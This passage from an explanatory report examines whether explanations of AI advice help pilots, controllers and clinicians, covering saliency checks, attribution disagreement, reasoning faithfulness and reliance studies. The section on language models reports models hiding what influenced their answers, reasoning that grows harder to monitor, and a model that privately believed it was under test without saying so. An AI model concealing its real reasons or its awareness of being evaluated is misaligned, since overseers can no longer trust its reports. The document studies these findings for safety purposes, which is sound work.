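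The researchers also shuffled the labels in the training data and trained new networks to memorize the wrong answers. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network is trained on shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the picture. Plain gradients, which measure how much the output would move if each pixel changed slightly, passed both tests. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. After randomization, people could still make out the bird in its maps, but whether each pixel counted for or against the answer was unrelated to the original map.

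Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. This may be why such maps are convincing, since people expect a network to use the outlines of objects. When Daedalean's system mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter, such a map would probably have highlighted the cone's outline, whatever caused the error.

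Later work complicates the verdict on particular methods. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that some of the failing methods had scored better than others on different measures of quality. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that results of the randomization test depend on the pictures and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on pictures built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. A failure may therefore reflect the test pictures as well as the method. Passing doesn't establish faithfulness either, because a map can change along with the network and still highlight the wrong things.

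*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends the warning to newer techniques. Its title comes from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard statistics of the time, they found apparent brain activity related to the emotions in the photographs. The paper reports a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random. From the network's internal numbers for 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple classifier could predict with some success whether a review was positive, although the network had learned nothing.

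*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running every explanation method on a randomized copy of the network as a control. A company could do this cheaply for a diversion display. If the explanations of the randomized network look as sensible as those of the real one, the method is no use. The paper considers it a deeper problem that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, and the control doesn't solve this.

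### Explanations that disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods, and 21 had seen different methods disagree about the same output in their daily work. Most of them cared less about the exact weights than about which factors ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the result.

The researchers turned these concerns into measurements. The simplest is the overlap between two lists of the k most important factors:

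feature agreement = (number of factors on both lists) / k.

If one method lists runway, fuel and weather for tonight's airport, and another lists runway, rescue services and approach lights, they share one of three factors, so their agreement is 1/3. Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on both a word and its rank for fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For images, the rankings from LIME and a Shapley method, which both weighed whole regions of the picture, had a correlation of 0.90, but those from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both weighed single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

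In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues asked people who work with these methods which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite method, or did not know how to decide.

Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is wrong, because they may measure different things, as Shapley weights with different baselines do. But a captain who sees one line of reasons doesn't know which method produced it, or that another would have produced different reasons. Agreement is also weak evidence that the reasons are true to the model if the methods share assumptions.

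Some of the instability is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" here means that it orders every pair of inputs. A computer has checked the proof. Suppose developers train a diversion model twice, and the two versions perform equally well. One relies more on runway length and the other more on rescue services, which usually go together. A complete and stable ranking has to put these two inputs in the same order for both versions, so it misdescribes one of them.

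The size of the effect depends on the type of model. ISA, the runway assistant at Alicante, uses boosted trees for its landing times. For boosted trees, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the weights of two equally useful inputs, where ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.9, one input could get about five times the weight of the other, though the paper's experiments showed that the formula needs a correction.

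A company can still rank the inputs faithfully for one fixed version of its model. But after the next update, crews might see the reasons in a different order even though the advice hadn't changed. The company could instead give up completeness and have the display treat correlated facts as one reason, such as "large, well-equipped airport". This reason would be vaguer but true of both versions.

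### Reasons written by a language model

A language model's written reasons need the same kind of testing, because a fluent model can make almost any choice sound plausible. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarizes two early experiments. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues put superficial cues into prompts and found that models could follow a cue and then justify the answer on other grounds. Lanham and colleagues cut the written reasoning short or inserted errors into it. The models could still reach the correct answer, which suggests that the answer did not always depend on the written steps.

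Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, tend to be more faithful. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a cue influenced the answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model, but it still left the influence out in about two cases out of five. Chua and Evans caution that they tested only one aspect of faithfulness.

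How often a model acknowledges a hint depends on the kind of hint, so a single percentage can be misleading. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If a diversion assistant behaved similarly, it might warn the crew about a suspicious instruction but fail to mention that it had adopted the dispatcher's suggestion. The crew might then take its advice as independent confirmation of the dispatcher's view.

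Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies in answers to ordinary questions. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and changes its reasoning to fit. For example, an assistant might say yes when a pilot asks whether Lyon is a better choice than Geneva, and yes again when asked the reverse, with plausible reasons each time. Models that think at length before answering were more faithful in this study too, but not entirely.

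The improvement may not last, because a model that can do more of its reasoning without writing it out can also leave more of what mattered out of its text. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Lie to Me* describes research that separates this problem from unfaithfulness, since a model can appear faithful in what it writes while omitting key factors. Such an omission may be as dangerous for an operator as a false reason.

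Testers can check citations similarly, by removing a cited weather report, asking the question again and seeing whether the advice changes. As with V and I, removing one document may change nothing if another contains the same fact. If the advice does change, the document influenced it, but the model may still have misread the document.

### The case for readable models

Rudin thinks these difficulties are a reason to stop explaining opaque models and use readable ones for high-stakes decisions. She argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, and nobody would need the original, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong 10% of the time and the reader cannot tell when, the reader cannot trust either the explanation or the model. A readable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes.

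She also thinks that an opaque model makes it harder for people to combine its output with what they know. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for this themselves, and many may not know that they need to. A captain would have the same problem with a system that leaves out runway closures. Both could see the omission if the model were readable.

An explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. A sufficient reason such as "long runway, good visibility" leaves out the landing system but is still exactly true, because if both conditions hold, the landing system can't change the recommendation. Rudin's argument against incomplete explanations is strong for stand-in models, which she mostly has in mind. It is also strong in practice for large neural networks, because finding a short sufficient reason for one can take too long.

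The usual reply to Rudin is the trade-off between accuracy and explainability that Gunning and Aha described. Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than the choice of algorithm did. She also reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors.

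Ranking airports also relies on structured data with meaningful inputs, so these examples count against using an opaque model for it.

Perception is a harder case. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is difficult to define there, but she believes designers can build some forms of it into a network without losing accuracy. For example, a network could compare parts of a picture with stored examples and show the pilot the closest match, although its measure of similarity would still be opaque. In 2018 Rudin had not encountered a high-stakes application that required a complete black box. Her observation is less persuasive today for systems that read free text, such as pilots' reports or airport notices, because language models do this far better than any small set of rules.

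Many systems could combine an opaque network with a readable rule. The network could turn a camera image or an airport notice into a simple statement, such as "runway closes at 22:00", and the rule could use that statement to rank the airports. The crew would still not know how the network had read the notice, but they could check the statement against it. This works only if a person can verify what the network produces, which would exclude a forecast that fog will clear by 15:00.

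### Research on models' internal workings

If researchers could read a network's internal workings, its designers could choose how much to explain, instead of having only a summary to offer. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, says opacity is one reason many safety-critical settings do not use AI, since nobody can fully set limits on a model's behavior and a few mistakes could be very harmful.

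According to Lindsey's December 2026 update, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Translating internal activity into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this. But its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

In one of these tools, described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a language model called the verbalizer receives a list of numbers from inside the model under study and writes a description. Another, called the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about the internal state. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being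 tested but did not say so.

A description can allow good reconstruction and still be false, because the two models could come to use wording that helps recover the numbers but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. A developer investigating a fault has time for these checks, but a crew reading a translation in flight does not.

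Other researchers are more hopeful about a full account. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, found that people can describe neurons in language models concisely and predict their activity. Prediction is a stricter test than plausibility, because a description that merely sounds right will give poor predictions. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* also defends the goal of full understanding. It points to progress in finding simple circuits (small groups of connected components that carry out one task) and to rigorous tests of their faithfulness.

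All of these methods have to separate what a network represents from what it uses. A translation of a diversion model's internal state might mention that the runway closes at 22:00, which would show that the information had reached the model but not that it affected the ranking. To find out, a tester would have to change the closing time, inside the network or in its input, and see whether the model still recommended the airport.

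## Whether summaries help operators accept good advice and reject bad advice

A faithful summary may not help operators tell good advice from bad. To find out whether it does, researchers have to watch people make decisions using advice that is sometimes wrong.

### Appropriate reliance and average accuracy

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. A summary can reduce one and increase the other, and an average over all cases can hide this.

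Suppose a diversion system is right 90% of the time. Pilots who reject its advice choose an airport themselves, and 70% of those choices are right. Without a summary, the pilots accept 80% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones. With a summary, they accept 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the results are:

| | Without the summary | With the summary |
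|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 720 | 810 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40 | 60 |
| Advice rejected | 240 | 130 |
| Right decisions after rejecting advice | 168 | 91 |
| Right decisions in total | 888 | 901 |

With the summary, the pilots accept more right advice and more wrong advice, and they become worse at telling the two apart. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong advice shrinks from 40 percentage points to 30, and accepted errors rise from 4% to 6% of all cases. Accuracy also rises, from 88.8% to 90.1%, but the pilots could have reached 90% by accepting all the advice without reading it. A company that measured only accuracy would conclude that the summary works.

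Accuracy rises because most of the advice is right. The pilots would have been right 70% of the time without it, so each additional right recommendation they accept adds only 0.3 right decisions on average, while each additional wrong one removes 0.7. The summary leads them to accept 90 more right recommendations and 20 more wrong ones, for a net gain of 27 − 14 = 13 right decisions.

With a less reliable system, the same change in behavior would do harm. If the advice is right in a share p of cases, the summary raises accuracy only when

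0.1 × 0.3 × p > 0.2 × 0.7 × (1 − p),

which means p has to be above about 82%. Suppose the system is right only half the time in one kind of emergency, and the pilots accept advice at the same rates as before. The summary then lowers their accuracy from 68% to 62.5%. If such emergencies are rare, this will barely affect the overall figure.

The average also treats all errors as equally bad. In the example, total errors fall from 112 to 99, but the pilots' own errors fall from 72 to 39 while accepted errors rise from 40 to 60. The summary therefore does more harm than good if an accepted error is, on average, more than 1.65 times as harmful as one of the pilots' own. This could easily happen if pilots who choose for themselves usually err by flying too far, while the system errs by sending them to a closed runway.

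### A recommendation that ignored the traffic

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 32 professional pilots came close to testing this. The pilots flew a simulator alone, with the diversion software on a tablet beside them. Zhang and colleagues gave eight pilots each of four versions, all built around the same table of nearby airports:

- **Table only.** The software gave no recommendations or highlights.
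- **Recommendations.** In an emergency, the software ranked the airports, recommended up to three and highlighted their problems.
- **Continuous support.** The software highlighted possible problems throughout the flight but never recommended an airport.
- **Combined.** The software gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

Each pilot went through the same three situations. In the first, an engine failed during the climb out of Geneva. The software recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a sound choice meant to establish trust, and 30 of the 32 pilots went there. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The software recommended Casablanca, and 31 pilots chose it. In each case, seven of the eight pilots with only the table made the same choice, so these decisions are weak evidence of the advice's effect.

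In the third situation, a power outage closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But it did not consider traffic, and many other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover. The researchers based this on a real closure in which Hanover had filled up. A pilot had described it to them in interviews published in *Resilience Through Appropriation* (Zhang, Storath and colleagues, 2023). The pilot had landed at an airport along the route instead, because a long wait over Hanover could have left him without enough fuel to go anywhere else.

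The researchers told participants beforehand that the software considered only what the table showed. They counted choosing Hanover as overreliance if the pilot had not thought about traffic.

| Version | Chose Hanover | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

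If recommendations made no difference, a gap at least as large as one pilot versus six, in the expected direction, would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But with eight pilots per version, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to choose Hanover, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 39 times. The researchers also compared the other two versions with the plain table, and a standard correction for three comparisons would raise the 2% to about 6%. The result is a good reason to worry about recommendations, but the experiment needs repeating with more pilots.

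The plain table looks less impressive in the last column, which shows how many pilots considered traffic. Seven of its eight users avoided Hanover, but two of them preferred Berlin because it was closer and did not mention traffic. The other five considered traffic, the same number as with the combined version. Only two pilots in the group with recommendations did, and both had ignored the software's suggestions and started from their own options.

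#### A true highlight that misled

The highlights, which were part of the software's explanation, may have contributed to the errors. Some alternatives to Hanover, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways, which the software marked in red. Pilots without highlights either said briefly that the wet runway was not critical or did not comment on it. Many of those who saw the red marking found it hard to ignore, although they also thought the runway was fine. One said he had looked at Hanover because of the marking.

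The red marking was true and faithful, but it drew attention to a harmless fact about Berlin, while the display omitted the decisive fact about Hanover. The experiment cannot show how much of the harm the highlights caused, because no version gave recommendations without highlights. Four of the eight pilots who had highlights but no recommendations chose Hanover, but the difference from the plain-table result could easily be due to chance.

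Telling the pilots in advance that the software used only the table was not enough for most of those who received recommendations. Zhang and colleagues did not test a permanent note on the display that the software did not account for traffic.

Pilots raised most of their questions about the software while they were using it. Seventeen of the 32 wanted to know exactly what it took into account, such as whether the flying time included the approach or whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three wondered why it had made a particular recommendation. Precise definitions may therefore be more useful to pilots than an explanation of the model, although the experiment did not test whether such definitions improve decisions.

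Some pilots tested the recommendations by editing the software's criteria to see whether the ranking changed. One tried to get the software to recommend his preferred airport, failed, and then thought further about his choice. For him, being able to test the advice partly substituted for an explanation.

### Studies of what pilots like and understand

The 2023 interviews collected only opinions. Eight experienced pilots looked at two click-through prototypes, one that ranked airports and one that only highlighted points to consider. They said they would not trust such a system blindly, but they also rejected deliberately working out how far to trust it while making a decision. That is a problem for any explanation designed to help them do so. Seven of the eight said that being able to rely on the system was a basic condition for using it.

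IPAS, the German Aerospace Center's assistant for choosing an alternate airport, shows pilots a few pieces of information from the AI's calculations, which they interpret using their own knowledge. In *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS*, Würfel and Flemisch (2024) report a test with seven airline pilots in five simulated emergencies. The pilots said the assistant helped them choose a suitable airport and consider more factors. They generally said they could understand the information it gave them.

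However, several pilots misread the small green and red arrows that marked how important each factor was to the AI. They thought the arrows predicted whether conditions would get better or worse, so a captain could easily reject a good airport because an arrow seemed to forecast worsening weather. Pilots also disagreed about whether red meant that a value was outside its limits or only that the AI considered it bad. Würfel and Flemisch left the effect on decisions to later experiments, so their study offers only the pilots' opinion that the assistant improved their decisions.

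### What air traffic controllers want explained

Air traffic controllers have been just as hard to satisfy. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked eight licensed controllers from four countries to imagine a busy sector in which an AI system detects a conflict between two aircraft and advises them to turn one and change the altitude of the other. The researchers described 11 purposes an explanation could serve and asked the controllers whether they would want an explanation for each purpose.

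| Situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 |
| Explaining the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 of 8 |
| Seeing why two similar conflicts got different advice | 6 of 8 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 of 8 |
| Agreeing with the advice | 1 of 8, and only on request |

Demand was strongest for work done mostly after the danger has passed. The same controllers tended to rank reporting and communication as the least important of the 11 purposes and safety as the most important, although the differences were not statistically significant. Two of the eight said that explanations for learning from the AI or comparing similar conflicts mattered more after the operation than during it.

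The last row of the table supports the concern that operators who share the system's mistake will not ask for its reasons. All eight controllers would accept advice that matched their own view, and seven would not want an explanation.

Controllers were divided over how useful an explanation would be when they disagreed with the advice. One said he would not need an explanation after rejecting the advice, while another thought one could completely change the decision. Such a change would be good if the AI had detected something the controller missed, but dangerous if the controller was right. The interviews were about an imaginary system, so they cannot establish which would happen more often.

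When asked about a new system they were unsure whether to trust, five of the eight controllers still considered explanations unnecessary. One pointed out that a distrustful controller would probably be skeptical of the explanation too.

#### Three European projects

European researchers in the TAPAS project also built prototype software that explained advice on managing air traffic flows and resolving conflicts between aircraft. They tested the software in a week of real-time simulations with Spanish controllers, trainers and industry representatives. According to CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, observation and feedback indicated "impressive user acceptance". This is evidence that controllers were willing to use the system, but it does not show whether they used it well.

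José Manuel Cordero, who coordinated TAPAS, compares explaining AI advice to explaining chess moves. Some moves need no explanation, others need a little, and beyond a certain point an exhaustive explanation is so complex that users have to trust the underlying logic. This fairly describes a controller's limits, but the controller then depends on someone else having checked the logic.

A second project, ARTIMATION, compared three displays. The first gave only the proposed solution, the second also marked good and bad solutions in green and red, and the third added a timeline, a less efficient alternative and what to do if the controller acted late. Fennedy and colleagues report that the controllers preferred the first display, which had no explanation. In another part of the project, controllers criticized three ways of explaining predicted takeoff delays because the factors listed had little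 relevance to operations.

MAHALO came closer to measuring decisions. It recorded whether controllers accepted and agreed with the advice, as well as their workload and opinions. The researchers varied how much the display revealed. It showed a proposed heading, a diagram of possible solutions, or the diagram plus a table of what the automation was doing and why. They also varied conformance, roughly how closely the advice matched the way a controller would have solved the conflict. According to Fennedy and colleagues' summary, conformance had an overall effect, but the amount of explanation did not.

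Accepting more advice helps only if the additional advice is right, and advice that resembles the controller's own solution may contain the same mistake.

### Clinicians and biased advice

In March 2025, Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA, held an online workshop on explainability, where experts from health care, industry, government and universities discussed OncoFlow, a tool that suggests cancer treatments. The MHRA called it a simulation workshop, but no clinical decisions were simulated. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* therefore records informed opinion, and the MHRA says it is not formal policy.

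The participants worried that too much explanation could overload clinicians and reduce their confidence, and that too little could lead to blind trust. They agreed that an explanation should make clear when a data source is missing. A patient's record may also leave out social circumstances and personal preferences, which clinicians usually learn by talking to the patient. Some participants suspected that clinicians who override an AI system may begin to doubt their own judgment. These are good hypotheses for a trial, and the participants wanted careful testing with users.

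*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested more specifically whether an explanation would help clinicians recognize a biased model. Hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some received predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. For some predictions, the display also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

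The biased predictions made the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI, and the highlighted images did not significantly reduce this effect. The explanations could have revealed the model's bias, because they pointed to parts of the image that were irrelevant to the diagnosis. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against explanations than the Hanover case, where the display lacked the decisive fact. These clinicians had a clue and still mostly failed to benefit from it.

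Recommendations can also help. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, a 2025 experiment, 35 emergency clinicians worked with a simulated AI system whose output was wrong a quarter of the time. They were still more likely to decide correctly when the display organized the information and recommended a treatment than when they had no AI support. But as the worked example shows, a higher average does not establish that people became better at rejecting wrong advice.

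Both experiments were short, and people may behave differently after months with a system that is nearly always right. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) warns that users may check a system's output less closely as they get used to it and see it perform well. The agency concludes that human oversight may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control. A summary that helps clinicians catch errors at first may not help later, so a hospital would need to keep checking whether it still works.

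### Experiments with members of the public

Most experiments on AI advice have used simple tasks and laypeople. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) reviews several of them. In work by Buçinca, Gajos and others, explanations did not reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it. The researchers think this happened because participants paid little attention to the explanations. In another study, people became overconfident even when the explanations contained no useful information.

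Buçinca and colleagues also tried "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can follow the advice. One version required participants to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's decision. Participants became somewhat better at ignoring wrong recommendations, though their overall performance did not change significantly. They liked these versions least. A company that chose its display by user preference would probably have rejected the designs that most reduced overreliance.

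Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations reduced overreliance under certain conditions, but they doubt that real applications often meet those conditions. Showing the model's confidence has repeatedly improved appropriate reliance, and they consider it more promising. It works only if the confidence figures are well calibrated.

The broadest review is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone that covers more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of them performed better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Explanations did not significantly change the result.

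Combining people and AI tended to help when the people outperformed the AI, and to hurt when the AI outperformed them. One likely reason is that people who know a task well can tell when to overrule the advice. That gives some hope for pilots, who know far more about airports than a typical online participant knows about an experimental task.

These experiments predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Today's systems make fewer errors on many tasks, but this does not make people better at noticing the remaining errors, and may make them worse at it if the MHRA is right about familiarity.

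### Giving evidence without a recommendation

Miller thinks the recommendation itself is part of the problem, because it fixes people's attention on one option and leaves them to accept or reject it. He compares today's systems to a friend called Bluster, who always gives an answer and defends it. A second friend, Prudence, asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, without offering an opinion.

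He proposes building systems like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI or hypothesis-driven support. A captain considering Berlin would see that it is close and has a slightly wet runway. The captain could then ask about Hanover and see its advantages and drawbacks in the same form. The software might narrow the list of airports to a manageable number, but the captain would decide which was best.

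This differs from a contrastive explanation, which usually supports the recommended airport by giving the weaknesses of the others and may not mention any of their strengths. Miller also argues that his design suits the way experts think. They tend to find a few likely options by intuition and then look for evidence about each. Good decision-makers look for evidence both for and against an option.

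When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. The vote measured only which friend people liked, and the experiments on cognitive forcing show that liking can predict performance poorly. People may also like the idea of Prudence more than they would like having to question her about five airports while a passenger is having a heart attack.

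Miller therefore recommends the proposal only for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. This would include many diversions but exclude collision avoidance. The proposal would not have solved the problem at Hanover by itself, because software without traffic data cannot list traffic as a drawback. Any benefit there would have come from leaving the pilot to think more freely.

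Zhang and colleagues describe a related design in medicine that reduces how much of a tissue image pathologists have to search but leaves the diagnosis to them. The system directs them to regions that might contain a tumor, without showing the model's prediction for those regions. Its designers set it to select too many regions rather than too few, so if a pathologist finds no tumor in any of them, the rest of the image is probably clear as well.

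#### Continuous support for pilots

The version of the diversion software that highlighted problems throughout the flight is based on a similar idea. Pilots already think about where they could land if something went wrong, and the display is meant to help them do so before an emergency. Unlike Miller's design, it mainly shows the drawbacks of each option, not the evidence for it.

Continuous support seems to have encouraged some independent thinking. During the medical emergency, five of the eight pilots with continuous support used a plan they had prepared earlier. With the combined version, six of the eight used the recommendation to confirm a choice they already had in mind. Pilots who had only recommendations more often started from the software's first suggestion and looked for a reason to reject it.

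The evidence that this prevents overreliance is much weaker. Three pilots chose Hanover with the combined version, compared with six with recommendations alone. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 16% of the time, according to the same kind of test the researchers used for their other comparisons. Continuous support without recommendations did slightly worse than the combined version, with four pilots choosing Hanover.

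Preparation also helped less when the emergency interrupted it or differed from what pilots had prepared for. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved. During the Hamburg closure, they had prepared for an urgent landing but needed a convenient airport near their destination. A system that depends on earlier preparation may therefore be least useful in an unexpected kind of emergency.

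Several pilots suggested showing the recommendation only after they had decided. One compared this to good practice between two pilots, because a captain who announces a preference first makes it harder for the first officer to disagree. The pilots' suggestion is the same idea as cognitive forcing.

#### The cost in time

In the diversion experiment, designs that make people think for themselves did not slow pilots down. After the engine failure, pilots decided about 85 seconds sooner with recommendations than with the plain table, about 99 seconds sooner with continuous support, and about 119 seconds sooner with the combined version. The differences among the three AI versions were not statistically significant.

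In the medical emergency, pilots were about 82 seconds faster with the combined version than with recommendations alone, though the difference was only borderline significant. This is probably because pilots who had not prepared needed time to check the recommendation. The two versions did not differ significantly during the Hamburg closure, when nobody was in a hurry.

These figures leave out the time pilots spent studying the display in normal flight, because the researchers started the clock when a pilot opened the software or switched it to emergency mode. Studying the display may barely interfere with other work on a quiet flight, but it could on a busy one, so a fair comparison would also have to measure how well pilots did that other work.

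### What the trials can show about rare emergencies

For now, most of the evidence has to come from simulators and online experiments, because researchers have little experience from real operations to draw on. In July 2026, Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij described AI for cockpits and control rooms as still in research and development (*Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*). The FAA introduced its route adviser for controllers only two months later.

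A simulator study with professionals can show how an error happens. Zhang and colleagues heard pilots reason aloud, saw them hesitate over a red marking, and learned that some had avoided Hanover without noticing the traffic problem. An online experiment with laypeople could not have produced these findings, because the participants would not have known that closing one airport diverts traffic to others nearby.

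Such a study is much worse at measuring how often the error happens. If six of eight pilots make the error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 93%. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in acceptance of wrong advice, as in the worked example, would take about 97 operators per version if each judged one wrong recommendation. Even if all 32 pilots in a study rejected the bad advice, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 9%.

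The setting also differed from a real flight. Each participant flew alone, but an airliner has two pilots, either of whom might have thought of the traffic. The participants also lacked some of their usual tools and knew that researchers were watching. These differences could have made the measured rate of overreliance either too high or too low.

Online experiments can recruit hundreds of people and change one feature at a time, so they can better separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of a recommendation. They can also reveal general habits, such as paying little attention to explanations. But a layperson may accept bad advice on an unfamiliar task because they have no better basis for a decision. Pilots can rely on training and procedures, and they also face fatigue, alarms and the risk of death, which no online task reproduces.

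Neither method easily captures how rare bad advice is in practice. A trial has to include enough wrong recommendations to measure anything, but participants who see one in every three or four cases will become suspicious. The pilots in the diversion experiment had flown a median of 1.5 real diversions in their careers. If a system is right 90% of the time, 81% of pilots would see no mistakes in two diversions. When the system first made an error, they would trust it more than almost any trial participant would.

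Airlines could narrow this gap using training they already provide. Pilots regularly practice emergencies in simulators, usually in crews of two and with their normal equipment. If an airline occasionally included a plausible but wrong recommendation among many good ones in these sessions, it could record how often crews accepted each kind. Over a few years this would produce far more decisions than a single experiment and could show whether crews become less careful as they get used to the system.
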